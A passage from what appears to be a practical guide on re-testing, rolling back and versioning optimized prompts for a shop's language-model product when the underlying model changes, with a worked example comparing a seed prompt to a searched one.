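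4. **Re-test after every change of model.** Run the seed and the current prompt on the new model with the same examples, including those for rare rules, safety and output format. Test every prompt in the product. If a judge model changes, have it rescore some old answers too, since its scores may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Providers can change a model without renaming it (see "Checking that the gain is real"), so a small monthly test is worthwhile as well.
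5. **Search again only if the errors call for it.** If the new model misreads the format or skips a step, try one added sentence first, as Nubank did. A full search may find nothing, as in the pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, where GEPA spent almost ten hours without improving on a hand-tuned prompt.
6. **Decide in advance when to go back.** Return to the last approved prompt at once if the new one breaks a safety rule or produces answers that the software can't read. Return to the seed if the found prompt no longer has a clear advantage over it.

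The last case is likely to arise with a stronger model, which may need less advice. Suppose the replacement model gets 168 of 200 messages right with the seed and 165 with the found prompt. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the seed is a tenth as long, so the shop should go back to the seed. Before switching, it should check whether the found prompt contains any company policy that the seed lacks, such as the refund rule, and copy that policy into the seed.

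The shop can return to an older prompt only if that prompt still runs. Kim found that 94% of the code changes required editing the program itself because developers had written the model's name into it. If the shop keeps the model's name, its settings and the prompt together in one versioned file, it can restore a tested combination in one step. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, there is no tested combination to restore, which is why step 4 includes the seed even when nobody plans to use it.
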